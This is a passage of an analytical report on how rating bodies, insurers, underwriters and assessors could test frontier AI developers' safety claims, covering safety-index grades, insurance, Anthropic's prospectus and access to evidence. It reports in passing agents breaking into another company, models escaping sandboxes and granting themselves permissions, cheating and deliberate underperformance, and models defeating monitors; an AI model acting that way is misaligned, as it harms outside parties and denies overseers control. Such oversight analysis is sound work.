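| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
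| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below 2.3, the value of a C+, and the report's text gives it a C+ in one place. xAI would have passed with a score of 0.7.

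A larger problem is that most of the grade concerns what companies disclose and promise. The institute describes only one domain, Current Harms, as covering demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes, and it makes up a sixth of the overall score. On that domain alone, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would rank above Meta, although Meta is fourth overall and neither Chinese company has published a safety framework. The benchmarks in that domain also do not measure the worst risks. One reviewer thought passing them showed only "basic functionality".

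The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A rater that relied on a survey would have recorded Anthropic's mistaken first answer about its training, which the company corrected only after METR asked for details. But none of the graded companies pays for the index, so the institute has little reason to hold back bad news. By DeAngelo's formula, the institute has a low chance of discovering a problem but probably a high chance of reporting one it finds.

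However, the institute campaigns on AI risk, so it isn't neutral. Two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing concern its own activities. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably refuse to sign, and because the indicators have no fixed weights, outsiders can't tell how much refusing lowers its grade.

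The index also appears only twice a year, with no surveillance between editions. In July, a month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had just come first in Risk Assessment. That grade may still be right, since OpenAI may have tested its models more thoroughly than its rivals did, but a credit agency would have reviewed its grade within days of a comparable event.

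### SaferAI's ratings and the study of safety frameworks

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, based on everything six companies had made public. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2 out of 5. xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management, as SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained in Time's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

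SaferAI has since narrowed its scope to safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it addresses it moderately and 100% if there is almost no room for improvement. Vague wording lowers the score, so a framework gets less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

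The scores are then combined into weighted averages. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet with similar criteria, Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for explaining which risks it had left out. The two criteria had equal weight, so Anthropic's score for known risks was 30%.

The first version of the study gave overall scores of 8% to 35%, and a revised version gave 8% to 34%. In the revised version, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%. None of the twelve had a proper process for discovering kinds of risk not yet identified, or stated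 in numbers how much risk it was willing to impose on society.

SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this, but an auditor in finance would generally not be allowed to judge its own work. They also published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, covering every score, so a sceptical reader can check whether they treated G42 too kindly.

This study relies even more heavily on documents than the index does, and it acknowledges that it therefore underrates companies with careful staff but thin frameworks and overrates companies that break their promises. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, yet released Grok 4 without a model card (some developers' term for a system card). A company can also get full credit for a danger threshold set so high that the model becomes dangerous well before reaching it.

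Ratings can also disagree because they measure different things. On the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research, Google DeepMind scores 20% and Meta 5%. In the framework study the two are almost level, because Google DeepMind's framework is full of discretionary phrases and Meta's describes concrete threats. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain and also drew on SaferAI's evidence, so agreement between the two organizations in that domain is weak confirmation of either rating. They also use different scales. Anthropic leads on both, but its B- from the Future of Life Institute looks respectable, while its 34% from SaferAI looks like a failure.

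### Too few catastrophes to check the grades

Even a rating body with full access to every developer could not calibrate its grades for catastrophic risk without waiting for catastrophes. None has occurred on the scale that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

If the chance of a catastrophe is p per company per year, the chance of getting through n company-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

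(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Eight companies over five years make 40 company-years, so the upper bound is 3/40, or 7.5% a year for each company. The actual risk may be lower, but the record alone can't rule out a risk that high. To support a claim that the risk is below 1% a year, the eight companies would need about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, which would take until the late 2050s if the count began in 2021. A company rated AAA by S&P has a default risk of roughly 0.07% a year. Showing that AI developers were as unlikely to cause a catastrophe would take more than 4,000 company-years, or over 500 years for the eight companies.

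It's harder still to show that companies with one grade are safer than companies with another. Suppose four companies with a good grade each have a true 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe each year, and four with a bad grade each have a 2% risk. Over ten years, one would expect 0.2 catastrophes in the first group and 0.8 in the second. There is a 36% chance that neither group would have any, in which case the rating body would have learned almost nothing about its grades. S&P Global Ratings, by contrast, recorded 145 corporate defaults in 2024 alone.

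The formula also assumes that company-years are independent and that the risk stays the same. Both assumptions are too generous, so 40 company-years are weaker evidence than the formula implies. Developers train their models in similar ways, so their models may share the same flaw. And a year of running chatbots safely is little evidence about the risk of running agents that can break into other companies.

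Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for engineers to calculate their probability from past cases, so they estimate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, which fail often enough to count. An AI rating body could try the same with monitors, filters and release gates. It would first need to know how their failures combine, and it couldn't assume that they fail independently if a model were trying to defeat them all.

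### Incidents and near-misses

Lesser incidents are the obvious substitute for catastrophes because they are more common. California's attorney general alleged 80 such incidents at OpenAI. A rating body could check whether companies with worse grades later have more agents that exceed their permissions, more stolen data or more safeguards that fail. It could also count near-misses, in which something went wrong but caused no harm, such as when a monitor stops an agent mid-attack.

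The number of unauthorised actions a company reports depends on how much it monitors its agents. Suppose the agents at company A take 100 unauthorised actions in a year, spread evenly over its sessions, and the company monitors a tenth of the sessions. The agents at company B take 40, and B monitors every session. If both monitors work perfectly and both companies publish all they find, A reports about 10 actions and B reports 40. B then looks four times as dangerous as A, even though its agents took fewer than half as many unauthorised actions. A rating body that marked B down would give every developer a reason to monitor less.

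A rating body can reduce this bias by grading detection separately from incidents, and by dividing the number of incidents by the number of sessions monitored. It would need internal logs for both, and neither index has such data. The Future of Life Institute's indicator for major incidents relies on publicly reported cases, though it also reflects how the company responded. Even for more familiar subjects such as fairness and privacy, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the standardised data needed to track progress over time do not exist. The law can help by requiring reports or by protecting the people who make them. American pilots, for instance, can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report in time.

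Small incidents may also have different causes from large ones. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. An independent panel later found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. But the rate of slips and falls was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Likewise, a developer could get much better at stopping its chatbot from giving offensive answers without becoming any less likely to lose control of an agent. A near-miss is useful evidence only if it shares most of its causes with the disaster. An agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company probably qualifies, because an agent that escaped for good would have to take the same first steps.

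Assessors can also collect outcome data themselves. They might attack each company's safeguards 1,000 times, count the successes, and compare the results with the grades within weeks, without relying on the company's own reports. This would calibrate a grade for resistance to attack but not one for the risk of catastrophe, so a rating body should grade the two separately.

### Do public grades reward paperwork?

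The case of xAI suggests that a developer can get a better score while dropping an important safety commitment. In October 2024, when SaferAI gave the company zero, Campos hoped that it would publish something within six months so that he could raise its grade. xAI did publish a draft framework and, in August 2025, a final one, which Stelling and colleagues gave 16%. But the final version left out specific danger thresholds that had been in the draft. Those thresholds would have been the most important commitment at that moment, because Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, already exceeded them on tests of cyber abilities.

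Mistral, which came last in the 2026 index, objected that the index penalises open-source efforts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The objection has some merit, because anyone can test a model whose weights are public, and developers get little credit for that kind of openness in a survey. However, Mistral also failed in Current Harms, where thin documentation can't explain its models' poor results on benchmarks run by outsiders.

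Defenders of public grades reply that grades push companies to disclose, and that disclosure makes other checks possible. The second claim is clearly right. METR could show that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was weak evidence only because Anthropic had included the survey in a report, and Mowshowitz could notice a reworded threshold only because both versions were public. Published commitments can also become legally enforceable. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. Stelling and colleagues found that several leading companies had recently added phrases such as "as appropriate".

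There is less evidence that the grades put pressure on companies. Five of eight companies answered the institute's survey for the Winter 2025 edition (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*), and five of nine did in 2026. xAI didn't answer in 2026, for the first time since the first edition. Meta rose from a D to a D+ after publishing a more detailed framework, but new laws in Europe and the United States were about to require such documents anyway. Grades did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their pledges to pause development. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, after weakening its pledge.

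The objection is therefore strong against anyone who reads the grades as measures of safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautioned that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The objection is weaker against grades that are accurately labelled as grades of disclosure. A rating body could grade what a company has disclosed separately from what an assessor has verified, and print "not verified" where nobody has checked. A company that disclosed nothing would still look bad, as it should, but readers could distinguish its silence from a known danger.

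### Credit ratings of AI developers

S&P and Moody's rate the debt of several companies that develop advanced AI, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Unlike AI raters, these agencies have confidential information, monitor companies constantly and have a long record of outcomes, but their grades do not cover safety.

In principle, a safety failure can lower a developer's credit rating. S&P first assesses a company's business, such as its market position, and then its finances, such as its debt relative to its earnings. It combines the two into a provisional grade, which it adjusts for other factors, including the quality of management. A safety failure could hurt a developer at each step by driving away customers, leading to lawsuits or revealing poor management. Governments can also cut off revenue. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5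 on national security grounds within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is unclear whether either agency has ever changed an AI developer's rating because of a safety failure, or how much weight they give to the risk of one.

Even if credit rating agencies gave safety a great deal of weight, their ratings would still measure how likely a company is to repay its lenders. Microsoft has long held S&P's AAA rating, while its safety framework scored 18% in SaferAI's study. Microsoft can be very likely to repay its lenders and still have a poor plan for dangerous models. One reviewer for the index mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over the safety of children. That is less than Meta's average daily revenue in 2024, so its lenders had little to fear from the finding. A very careful start-up, on the other hand, may default because it runs out of money.

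Credit risk and safety risk differ most for the worst outcomes. If a developer with $50 billion in assets caused $500 billion in damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, and its lenders would lose no more than they had lent. Most of the loss would fall on people who had never lent it anything, and a credit rating does not measure their losses.

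## How would an insurer or a securities underwriter test the claims?

A liability insurer takes on some of the losses that a developer's lenders can ignore. If a model harms strangers and a court holds the developer responsible, the insurer pays the damages up to a limit, so believing a false safety claim can cost it money. A bank that sells a developer's shares to the public can also lose money, because investors can sue it if the offering documents were misleading.

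### The insurer's tools

An insurer usually starts with an application form. The insurer might ask a developer what share of its agents' sessions it monitors, who can overrule a release gate and what has already gone wrong. The developer attests to its answers, and if an important one turns out to be false, the insurer can often cancel the policy retroactively and refuse to pay. For a large policy, the insurer may also send engineers or hire specialists to inspect the customer.

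The insurer then sets a price or refuses to sell a policy. The policy limit caps what the insurer will pay, and exclusions leave some kinds of loss uncovered. Conditions release the insurer from paying if the customer fails to do certain things, such as keep a monitor switched on.

Insurers need these tools partly because of adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose careful developers have expected losses of $1 million a year and careless ones $3 million, and an insurer can't tell them apart. If equal numbers apply, it has to charge each at least $2 million a year to break even. The careful developers may find that too expensive and leave, and the insurer then loses $1 million a year on each careless one. Insurers also face moral hazard, in which people take less care once someone else will pay for their mistakes. Conditions and limits reduce it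 by leaving part of the cost with the customer.

Application forms are weak evidence by themselves. International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers concluded only after a ransomware attack in 2022 that the company had protected just its firewall this way, and sued to cancel the policy. The two sides agreed to void it, which saved Travelers money. If an insurer voided an AI developer's policy after its system had caused harm, the victims would have no insurance to claim on.

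An insurer that catches a false claim in time can privately raise the price, add an exclusion or turn the developer away. The public benefits only if the developer fixes the problem to get cover, or if customers or regulators insist on seeing proof of insurance.

### What a policy limit does to the incentive

Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss, and a safeguard would cut that chance to 0.3%. The insurer's policy has a limit of $50 million.

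| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to everyone | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| Expected payout by the insurer | $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

The safeguard is worth 40 times as much to everyone together as to the insurer. The insurer would be unwise to spend more than $100,000 a year verifying it, but even an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000. Since the insurer saves 0.2% of its policy limit, the limit would have to be at least $150 million to justify the cheapest of these audits, and $500 million to justify one costing $1 million. Several insurers would normally share a policy that large. If ten shared the $500 million policy equally, each would save only $100,000 and would prefer that one of the others pay for the audit.

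The insurer could instead make the developer pay for the audit. A rich developer might agree, because it would have to cover the other $1.95 billion itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, so Anthropic could cover that amount and would lose about 39 times as much as its insurer if this safeguard failed. A $2 trillion loss, however, would far exceed Anthropic's money.

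Policy limits also give insurers more reason to focus on smaller losses. If another safeguard cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 10% to 5%, the insurer would save an average of $500,000 a year. That is five times its saving from the first safeguard, although the total saving for all parties is only an eighth as large. An insurer with a $50 million limit would therefore gain more from studying data leaks and wrong answers than from studying catastrophes.

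### AI insurance in late 2026

AIUC bases its insurance for AI agents on a standard called AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To certify an agent, an accredited auditor examines the company's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent, for example by trying to jailbreak it or make it leak data. A certificate lasts a year, and testers repeat the technical tests at least every quarter. AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million, and in February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced insurance based on the certification.

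AIUC-1 goes well beyond an application form, because testers try to make the agent fail. The standard also includes safeguards against catastrophic misuse. But a certificate applies to a particular agent that a company sells or uses, so it provides little evidence about whether the underlying model would sabotage its developer or whether thieves could steal the model's weights.

Other insurers also mainly serve businesses that use AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian firm that sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses a model, then insures the customer against it performing worse than expected. Such policies can leave large gaps. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others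 exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. An insurer could argue that the black-box exclusion applies to almost any large language model.

Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law, but had added them to few policies so far.

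An insurer has no reason to test safety claims if it excludes AI, and it has not tested them if it covers AI by accident, as many older policies that don't mention AI may do. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded computer attacks from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. Selling a separate policy at least gives the insurer a chance to ask about the risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier developers.

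Little is publicly known about frontier developers' own insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Under the assumptions in the example above, insurers would save $600,000 a year on a $300 million limit, enough to pay for an audit at the lowest level. But no insurer appears to have announced that it required an independent safety audit as a condition of a frontier developer's cover.

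*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophe might exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anthropic has a reason to stress what it can't insure, since such warnings protect it from lawsuits, but the size of the policies on offer supports this warning.

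### Have insurers made other industries safer?

Supporters of AI insurance hope that insurers will act as private regulators and demand safeguards that governments have not required. Their best example is the insurance of steam boilers, which often exploded in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before insuring them and continued to inspect them afterward. In many years it spent more on inspections than on claims.

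Zachariah Allen, who owned a mill in Rhode Island, took unusual precautions against fire, but his insurer would not lower his premium. In 1835 he and other mill owners founded a mutual insurer, one owned by its customers. It inspected members' mills and charged lower premiums for well-protected ones. Because the members paid for one another's fire losses, they had a reason to keep careless owners out. Insurers later helped fund the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on electrical goods.

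Insurers helped make boilers safer, as did state boiler laws and a common code that engineers agreed on. Insurers were well placed to discover problems. An inspector could see corrosion or test a safety valve, and boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked. The insurer also paid for much of the damage, so it benefited when its advice was right.

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent, though a less encouraging one. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, argued in *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) that insurers had done little to make their customers more secure. Insurers lacked reliable data on which safeguards worked, and attackers kept changing their methods. A single attack can also hit thousands of customers at once, as could a flaw in an AI model that thousands of businesses use.

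Insurers might have learned more from their customers' losses, but lawyers often made that harder. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by the insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with cyberattacks. It found that lawyers commonly take charge after an attack and try to keep the findings confidential, in case victims sue. Some tell investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements. Insurers then pay for the loss without properly learning its cause. An AI developer facing lawsuits after an incident would have the same reason to keep its findings from its insurer.

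Insurers also have a weak incentive to find out which safeguards work, because competitors can copy their findings. Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz made this argument in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). If an insurer spent $10 million studying AI monitors, its rivals could soon ask for the same monitors on their own application forms without sharing the cost.

Insurers changed their contracts after a cyberattack caused very large losses. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which several governments attributed to Russia, spread through companies around the world. The drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck. Lloyd's then told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies starting in 2023, which reduced the insurers'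 exposure but did nothing to prevent another attack.

Cyber insurers have a better record since 2021. After heavy ransomware losses, American cyber premiums more than doubled within a year, and many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication and secure backups. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaires with their later claims. Customers that said they had hardened their systems, for example by disabling features attackers exploit, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Marsh McLennan relied on the customers' own answers, and these customers may have been more careful in other ways too. Still, only an insurer or broker with many customers can make this kind of check on safeguards. AI insurers could do the same for data leaks and runaway agents within a few years, but not for catastrophes, which are too rare.

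Nuclear power is the best precedent for insuring rare disasters, and its record is mixed. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance per site from private insurers. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers together cap the owners' liability at roughly $16 billion.

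Cristian Trout proposed similar rules for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, even if they had not been negligent, and would have to carry insurance. He expected insurers to model the causes of accidents, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation, as he found nuclear insurers had done. Trout also addressed the "winner's curse", in which the insurer that most underestimates an unfamiliar risk offers the lowest price and wins the customer. Nuclear insurers reduced this problem by sharing the risk in a pool instead of competing for it.

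The pool sends its own engineers to inspect plants, and the shared second layer gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run reactor. Owners' peer reviews also affect what they pay for property insurance. But American reactors also need a federal licence, and government inspectors work at the plants every day, so the insurers' effect is hard to separate from the regulator's. And $16 billion would not cover the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at around $190 billion.

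Trout did not see insurance as a substitute for regulation. By January 2026 he was working for AIUC, which could profit from mandatory insurance, but his nuclear example gives as much reason for caution as for optimism. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, could cause rare catastrophes, but it lacks nuclear power's licensing. Its insurers would also face attackers who adapt, as cyber insurers do. Insurers will probably make AI agents more reliable in ordinary business before they do much about the dangers that safety frameworks address.

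### Why banks have to check what they sell

A securities underwriter is a bank that helps a company sell shares or bonds, often by buying them and reselling them to investors. In the United States, the company must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes the prospectus, which describes the company and its risks to investors.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a company's registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Investors generally do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even if it was honest and careful. Its directors, the underwriters and any experts who agreed to be named are also liable unless they prove that they did their job properly (the due-diligence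 defence). An underwriter's liability is capped at the total price of the shares it underwrote, and defendants can reduce the damages by proving that the shares fell for other reasons.

What a bank must do depends on who made the statement:

- For a statement made on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, the bank needs only to have had no reasonable ground to think it false.
- For everything else, the bank must investigate reasonably and have reasonable grounds to believe that the statement is true.

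A federal court explained the second duty in 1968, in a case about BarChris, a company that built bowling alleys. The underwriters had asked BarChris's managers good questions but had not checked the answers against contracts and other records. The court held that the managers' word was not enough. In 2004, after the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed, a court ruled that a bank can't ignore warning signs even when the accounts have been audited. WorldCom's banks paid about $6 billion in settlements.

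A developer's safety statements normally fall under the stricter duty, because no expert has taken legal responsibility for them. Suppose a developer writes in its prospectus that it monitors every run of its agents. Under BarChris, the underwriting banks should look at the logs, or hire someone who can, before accepting the claim. If an AI auditor agreed to be named as an expert on the statement, the banks could do less checking, but investors could sue the auditor.

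Credit rating agencies show how assessors may respond to such an offer. From 1982, an SEC rule exempted their ratings from liability under section 11. Congress repealed the exemption in July 2010, after the agencies' ratings of mortgage securities had proved badly wrong. Moody's, S&P and Fitch then refused to let companies name them as experts. SEC rules required some prospectuses for asset-backed bonds to include ratings, so sales of those bonds almost stopped. Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not object if it left the ratings out. They extended this indefinitely in November, and the agencies kept selling ratings without accepting the liability.

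AI assessors have even stronger reasons to refuse. METR takes no payment from developers, and a nonprofit of its size could not pay damages on a large share offering. An auditor with insurance might accept liability for a narrow statement, such as that a company ran a required test on a certain date, but would be rash to accept it for a claim that a model posed a very low risk of catastrophe. The SEC could reduce AI assessors' liability, but investors would then have less reason to rely on them.

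### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic is the first of the two companies to put its safety statements through this process. Both filed confidential drafts by early June (AP, 2026). Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October. It priced its shares on 18 November, the day the SEC declared the statement effective (Anthropic, 2026). It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion. Investors in its earlier private funding rounds had no protection under section 11.

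The SEC does not check whether registration statements are true. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate. The checking therefore fell mainly to Anthropic, its lawyers and the underwriting banks. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 underwriters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Banks normally keep their due diligence confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them tested a safety statement.

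Some statements in the filing are easy to test. Anthropic wrote that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of its directors, is intended to be an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". A bank can examine the trustees' finances. It can also judge the trust's power from the voting rules, which is worth doing because Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

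Most of what Anthropic wrote about safety consists of warnings. The company warned that its safeguards may be inadequate and that its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, could be "circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises it. It also disclosed that its models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given", according to a passage that Bloomberg Law quotes. A company that admits its safeguards may fail is harder to sue when they do. Section 11 therefore encourages developers to warn broadly, but gives them less reason to state precisely how well a safeguard works.

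A warning can still mislead if what it warns of has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because it had described security failures as a possibility when it already knew of one. That case concerned a different securities law, but investors could make the same argument under section 11. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research. If it had already met the threshold by 18 November, as Cotra believes, investors could argue that "may" was false. They would also have to show that the difference mattered to someone buying the shares. That is doubtful, because faster research might have made the shares more attractive.

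Developers can also present a safety claim as an opinion. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. A developer might fail this test if it told investors that it believed the risk from automated research was very low, but didn't mention that its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

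Section 11 protects investors, so a safety statement matters under it only if it could affect the shares' value. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic's filing has little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus about them. CBS News notes that the filing does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company. A second prospectus would help only if someone other than shareholders could sue over it, or if a regulator checked it.

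The banks also have a strong interest in the sale, because they earn most of their fees only if it goes ahead and face liability only if investors later lose money and sue. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the autumn Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying credit rating agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings once they listed. It compares the pressure on the agencies with the years before 2008. It is hard to see the banks as neutral, though the lobbying doesn't mean that they neglected their own checks.

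OpenAI has not published a registration statement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing as "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that by November the company was considering a 2027 listing. Until a registration statement takes effect, nobody can sue OpenAI or its banks under section 11, and outsiders can't compare what it tells investors about safety with what it writes in its system cards.

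## What can outside assessors see inside an AI company?

Insurers, banks and auditors can test a safety claim only if they get relevant evidence, and AI companies hold most of it. With black-box access, an assessor can send requests to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals and some of the company's records. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights.

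These terms mostly describe how much of a model an assessor can examine, but many safety claims are about the company that develops it. An assessor who had the model's weights but no company records might never learn whether the company had followed its own release policy. It is more useful to start with the claim and ask what evidence would test it.

### Which evidence tests which claim

| Evidence | What it can reveal | A claim that assessors can't test without it |
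|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | How the model responds to ordinary requests and to attacks | The public version refuses to help with cyberattacks |
| Reasoning traces | Whether a model recognised a test, cheated or held back | A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would notice a plan to deceive the developer |
| Versions without safeguards | What the underlying model can do | Even without its filters, the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon |
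| Training data and checkpoints (versions saved during training) | When a behaviour appeared, and whether training rewarded it | Training gave the model no incentive to work against its developer |
| Monitoring logs | What agents did inside the company, and how much of it the monitor covered | No monitored agent exceeded its permissions last quarter |
| Compute records | Which training runs took place, and how large they were | The company left no large model out of its safety tests |
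| Incident files | What happened, in what order, and when staff noticed | Staff stopped the agents within an hour of the first alert |
| Decision records | Who approved a release, when and on what evidence | The safety team had the final test results before it approved the launch |
| Staff interviews | Gaps between written policy and daily practice | Employees feel free to object to an unsafe launch |
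| Internal messages | What staff knew and thought at the time | Nobody discussed the fault before the launch |

The evidence in each row is necessary for the claim beside it but may not be sufficient. Monitoring logs, for instance, cover only the sessions the company monitored. To find out whether other agents were running, an assessor would also need compute records.

Reasoning traces help assessors because a model that fails a task on purpose can produce the same output as one that cannot do it. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also detected many cases of cheating.

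A model that lets people shut it down in a test may be safe, or its developer may have trained it to pass that kind of test. Assessors can tell which is true only if they have access to records such as the training data, as John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, explained in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

Internal messages are valuable because staff usually wrote them before they knew that an assessor would ask, but they can still be poor evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls very little weight because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR itself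 estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed.

### Usual practice

Most outside assessors see little of what happens inside an AI company. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and on products anyone could use. When developers gave more access, it was usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. Developers could also substantially influence what assessors examined, when they examined it and what they published.

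The main exception was testing before a release. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside testers used their own methods to examine long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cyber abilities. But tests shortly before a launch come too late to catch what a model does during training or while the company's staff use it. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal cybersecurity exercise.

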